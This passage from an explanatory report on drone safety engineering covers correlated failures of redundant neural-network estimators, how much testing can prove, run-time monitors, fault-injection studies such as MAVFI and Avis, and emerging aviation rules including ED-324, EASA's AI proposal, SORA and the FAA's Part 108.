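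| Route to the accident | Independent, per million flights | 5% shared, per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Both position sources fail | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| One fails and the software follows it | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| The flight computer fails | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 7.9 |

With independent sources, a double failure happens once in 100 million flights, and an engineer could reasonably ignore it. With 5% of failures shared, it happens about 500 times as often and becomes the largest entry in the table. The calculation uses the beta-factor model:

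P(both fail) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

Here p is the failure probability of each source and β is the fraction of failures that the sources share. The first term is 5 in a million and the second is 9 in a billion. Adding a third source with the same weakness would shrink only the second term, which is already negligible. Halving p would halve the first term, while cutting β from 5% to 1% would divide it by five.

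A parachute could serve as a fallback, opening when the two positions disagree or the flight computer stops responding. If it worked 99 times out of 100, it would reduce the combined rate of the second and third routes to 0.03 per million flights. But it too would prevent almost none of the shared failures, because two positions that are wrong in the same way agree. The parachute would also bring the drone down about once in 5,300 flights, usually when the software would have chosen the correct position.

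### Two networks trained on the same data

If engineers train two redundant neural networks on the same data, the fraction of failures they share may be well above 5%, even if their designs differ. A second network adds little weight, but it may therefore provide less redundancy than expected.

Suppose one flight in 1,000 meets conditions missing from the training data, such as fog, and each network fails on 10% of those flights and on no others. Each network then fails on one flight in 10,000, as in the earlier example. Even if the networks fail independently of each other within those flights, both fail on one flight in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent across all flights. If the difficult conditions are rarer but harder, affecting one flight in 5,000 and causing each network to fail on half of them, both fail on one flight in 20,000.

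Failures are also correlated in ordinary software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks usually have more in common than those programs did, because both learn the same errors from wrong labels in a shared dataset.

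Engineers can estimate β by counting how often the second network fails when the first one does, but this takes many failures. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 5%, they need 59 failures of the first network, with the second network failing in none of them. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that means about 590,000 hours of flight. Replaying recorded flights through both networks is much faster, but it reveals only the weaknesses that the recordings trigger.

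A sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as a radio altimeter alongside a camera, provides better redundancy than another neural network. The two sensors may still share a power supply, a clock or a map, so engineers also have to trace what each one depends on.

### How much testing can prove

If a drone fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance that it flies n hours without a failure is about e^(−n·p). This chance drops to 5% when n·p is about 3. A test of n hours without failures therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

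To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day would take just over a year. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining the network changes the system under test, so strictly the count restarts with each update unless engineers can show that earlier flights are still relevant. The result also applies only to the conditions tested, so flights in clear weather can't establish the failure rate in fog.

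A fault tree can multiply the failure rates of two estimators only if they fail independently. Showing that one estimator fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, and multiplying the rates of two such estimators gives less than one double failure in 100 million hours. But showing by flight tests that shared failures occur less than once in a million hours takes three million hours without one. Most of the evidence for independence therefore has to come from the design.

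For some learned components, engineers can check every input instead of a sample. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells an aircraft which way to turn or climb. The full system looks up its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. A small neural network can reproduce most of the table, but an occasional wrong answer could steer an aircraft towards another.

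Their solution works as follows:

1. The researchers train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They run it on every entry and record each one that it gets wrong.
3. The aircraft carries the network and a short list of corrections.
4. In flight, the software checks the list first and uses the network only if the list has no entry for that situation.

In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the entries. The network and the list together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the horizontal table and more than ten times smaller than the vertical one. They were correct for every entry, but this doesn't guarantee that they are correct for situations between two entries.

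This method can't certify a learned estimator that uses a camera, because it requires a table of the right answer for every input. Even if each pixel were only black or white, the number of possible 224 by 224 pixel images would have more than 15,000 digits. The collision-avoidance network also takes the other aircraft's distance and direction as inputs. If those are wrong, its advice will be correct for the inputs but may be wrong for the actual encounter.

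Developers can also prove mathematically that a network has certain properties. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex, a tool that proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks. However, the computing time grows exponentially with network size. Faster methods exist, but a comparison of several found none that was both complete and practical for large networks.

### Run-time monitors and fallback controllers

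If engineers can't prove that a component always works, they can build a simpler system to take over when it fails. This approach is called run-time assurance, and ASTM International, a private standards organisation, describes it in its standard F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The complex component, which may be a neural network, does the normal work. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, and if so, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. Of these parts, only the monitor, switch and recovery function need the usual certification evidence.

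Suppose a learned estimator fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 99% of these failures, and the fallback controller fails once in 1,000 uses. Missed failures then cause ten accidents per million hours, and fallback failures after a correct alarm cause about one more. False alarms also make the drone rely on the fallback, so one false alarm per 100 hours causes another ten accidents per million hours. The total is 21, compared with 1,000 without the monitor. With one false alarm per hour, however, false alarms alone would cause 1,000 accidents per million hours, as many as flying without the monitor.

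Monitoring a learned estimator is harder than monitoring a learned controller. A controller's monitor can compare the drone's position and speed with safe limits, regardless of how the controller computes its commands. But a false position estimate makes this check unreliable unless the monitor has information that doesn't come from the estimator.

Such a monitor is in part a second estimator with the same problems, but it can be much less accurate than the component it checks. An ordinary barometer isn't accurate enough to guide a precise landing, but it could have shown that the two MK30s at Pendleton were still high above the ground. A monitor can also reject a camera-based position whose protection level is too large.

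ASTM F3269 is a voluntary standard, so a manufacturer has to follow it only if a regulator or a contract requires it. A regulator may also accept it as one way to meet a broader safety rule.

### Injecting faults: MAVFI and Avis

A fault tree needs to include the chance that a component failure leads to an accident. Engineers can estimate this by deliberately causing faults in simulation, a technique called fault injection.

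*MAVFI* (2021) measures how a drone's whole flight is affected by silent data corruption, in which a computing error changes a number without warning. For example, one flipped bit in memory can turn a small number into a huge one. The framework injects such errors into the perception, planning and control software. Measuring the whole flight matters because the software may smooth out one wrong number before it reaches the motors, while another may put a false obstacle in the map and send the drone on a detour.

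*MAVFI* also tests two ways to detect and correct these errors without the extra weight of duplicate computers. A Gaussian model of normal values eliminated up to 63.5% of the extra flight time the errors caused. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and does badly on abnormal data, eliminated up to 73.0%.

These results don't apply to mistakes that a neural network makes when the hardware is working correctly. If a network misreads an image taken in fog, three computers running it would produce the same wrong answer. The autoencoder might detect an unusual output, but it could miss a false position that is plausible.

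In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied 215 bugs that users had reported in ArduPilot and PX4 between 2016 and 2019. Errors in how the software handled a failed sensor made up only 20% of these bugs, but 40% of the ones that caused crashes.

In one crash, a drone's IMU failed less than 2 m above the ground, at the end of a landing. ArduPilot correctly detected the failure, but its fallback, flying home using GPS, caused the crash. GPS altitude was too imprecise for a climb that started so low, although the same fallback would have been safe at normal height. The drone would have been fine if the software had finished the landing.

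Testing every possible sensor failure would take far too long. A drone with seven sensors has 127 combinations of failed sensors, and the software reads its sensors at least 1,000 times a second, which gives more than 100,000 possible tests for each second of flight. Taylor and colleagues reasoned that failures within one flight mode, such as cruise or landing, usually have similar effects, so Avis concentrates its tests on the moments when the drone changes mode.

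Avis found unsafe situations 2.4 times as efficiently as a method that used statistics from earlier tests to choose the next failure. It also found ten previously unknown bugs, and developers had confirmed two of them by the time the paper appeared. When the researchers put five known bugs back into the software, Avis found all five and the other method found none. The researchers chose these bugs themselves, so the result may overstate the difference.

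Avis simulates only clean failures, in which a sensor stops sending data and the software detects the failure. It doesn't simulate a sensor that keeps sending believable but false readings, which is how a learned estimator is most likely to fail. The simulated flights also have no obstacles or bad weather, and failed sensors never recover.

The 2024 attack studies by Kim and colleagues and by Dash and colleagues filled part of this gap by using false readings instead of failed sensors. Neither shows how drones respond to the errors that neural networks make without an attack. A similar test for a learned estimator would replay its real errors, with the uncertainty it reported, at each change of flight mode.

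Fault injection can't provide the failure rate for the whole drone. If a simulated drone crashes in 20 of 100 tests with a certain fault, engineers can put 20% into the fault tree, but they still need to know how often the fault occurs in service.

### ED-324: a standard for machine learning in aircraft

The standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE International have worked since 2019 on a joint guideline for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In conventional certification, engineers trace every part of the software back to a requirement. They can't do this with the millions of numbers in a neural network, so the guideline focuses on the training process, the data and the measured performance.

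Under the draft described in SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), engineers must train a learned component on examples with known answers, finish the training before it enters service, and use it only in functions up to development assurance level C. Aviation standards grade software by the effect an error could have, from level A (catastrophic) through level C (a significant reduction in safety margins) to level E (no effect on safety).

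Most inertial and camera networks in this field could meet the first two limits, because engineers train them in advance against a known path. The Caltech method that updates one layer of a network in flight would not meet them. It is less clear whether Neural-Fly would, because its network stays fixed while the software adjusts the weights applied to its output.

The third limit matters more because if a network is a drone's only source of position above a crowd, the hazard analysis could easily require more than level C, and the developer couldn't use the guideline. In some designs, SAE's general standard for aircraft systems, ARP4754, allows a lower level for one component if an independent component meets the higher level. A developer could therefore pair a level C network with a conventional monitor, but would have to show that the two are independent.

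Experts disagree about how much machine learning they can safely allow in aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that machine learning can help with tasks that conventional engineering struggles with, such as seeing in poor visibility. Christensen and colleagues cite projects that fitted learned components into ordinary certification up to level C, including one that classifies runway signs, but say that higher levels need AI-specific methods. The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments.

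SAE and EUROCAE had hoped to publish the guideline in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Neither organisation can make it binding, but regulators could accept it as a way to meet their rules. Developers already refer to it; for example, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites both the draft and European guidance.

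### EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI in aviation, on 10 November 2025, but it isn't binding yet. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should eventually allow AI to be used across aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

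The most important requirement for a learned estimator concerns its operational domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA explains that its proposal would require organisations to define this domain and show that their training, validation and test data represent it. They would also have to keep the datasets independent and monitor the system's performance in service. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and doesn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning during operation.

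A developer would therefore have to state, for example, whether a landing network works in fog, and support the claim with data. A random split of images from the same runways, as in the study by Valentin and colleagues, would be weak evidence of independence. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will notice if the data change over time.

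*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its training. For example, if a system is meant to work in light rain, its developer has to decide how many rainy images to collect, at what intensity of rain and over which kinds of ground.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose inputs and decisions people can't understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. This demand is reasonable for a system that advises a pilot, but much harder to apply to a network that corrects a drone's velocity 20 times a second, since nobody could review each estimate. Recording inputs, innovations and stated uncertainties would at least let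 investigators reconstruct a failure.

EASA's classification of AI systems also fits estimators awkwardly. It has four levels, from automated information processing to advanced automation with little or no human involvement. An estimator could be classed as simple information processing even though, on an unattended delivery drone, it directly affects where the aircraft flies. A sensible assessment would therefore depend mainly on the harm a wrong estimate could cause.

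Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve the higher levels before 2035. EASA's technical guidance is moving faster. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including flights with no human present. The consultation ended on 12 August.

### Rules for drone flights: SORA and Part 108

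Most small drones never go through the certification process that ED-324 was designed for. In Europe, their operators are more likely to use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. SORA version 2.5 was published in 2024.

Under SORA, the operator uses the risks of hitting people on the ground and colliding with aircraft in the air to determine an assurance level from I to VI. This level sets how strictly the drone, crew and procedures must meet a list of safety objectives. Level IV corresponds to about one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours, and level VI to one in a million. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating these rates through testing alone would take about 30,000 flight hours without a failure for level IV and three million for level VI.

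SORA treats a learned estimator as part of the drone and counts its errors towards loss of control. It has no separate test for neural networks. For flights beside more sensitive areas, SORA can also require that no single failure takes the drone beyond its safety buffer. A drone whose navigation and geofence use the same learned position would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because one false estimate could make both fail.

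EU rules require a risk assessment for drone flights in the specific category, and EASA accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) as one way to carry it out. At SORA's lower risk levels, operators can declare their own compliance with many of the safety objectives. This keeps costs reasonable for low-risk flights, but a learned estimator may enter service without any outside check of its stated uncertainty.

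In the United States, the FAA has proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Operators currently need individual waivers for many of these flights. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* calls the proposed rules "performance-based", meaning that they specify what a drone must achieve and leave the choice of technology largely to the manufacturer. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet standards accepted by the FAA, so the treatment of a learned estimator would depend heavily on those standards and the tests they require.

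Part 108 is also late, and it isn't binding until it takes effect. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, and a presidential order required a final rule by 2 April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). *Beyond Line of Sight*, by the think tank CSIS, says that the FAA sent a draft to the White House for review only in July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under review on 3 December, shortly before a new deadline.

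The main dispute concerns which aircraft must give way. Under the original proposal, a drone would have to avoid crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but would generally have priority over those that don't. Drone companies prefer this because receiving a broadcast is easier than detecting a silent aircraft with a camera or radar. Private pilots object that many light aircraft have no equipment for broadcasting their position. CSIS notes that the FAA reopened comments on right of way, position broadcasts and detection equipment in January 2026.

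The outcome will determine how much drones have to rely on learned perception. If every aircraft must broadcast its position, a drone can use those reports, although they contain errors. If drones must also avoid aircraft that don't broadcast, many will probably need neural networks to detect those aircraft in camera images, and manufacturers will have to show how often the networks miss one.
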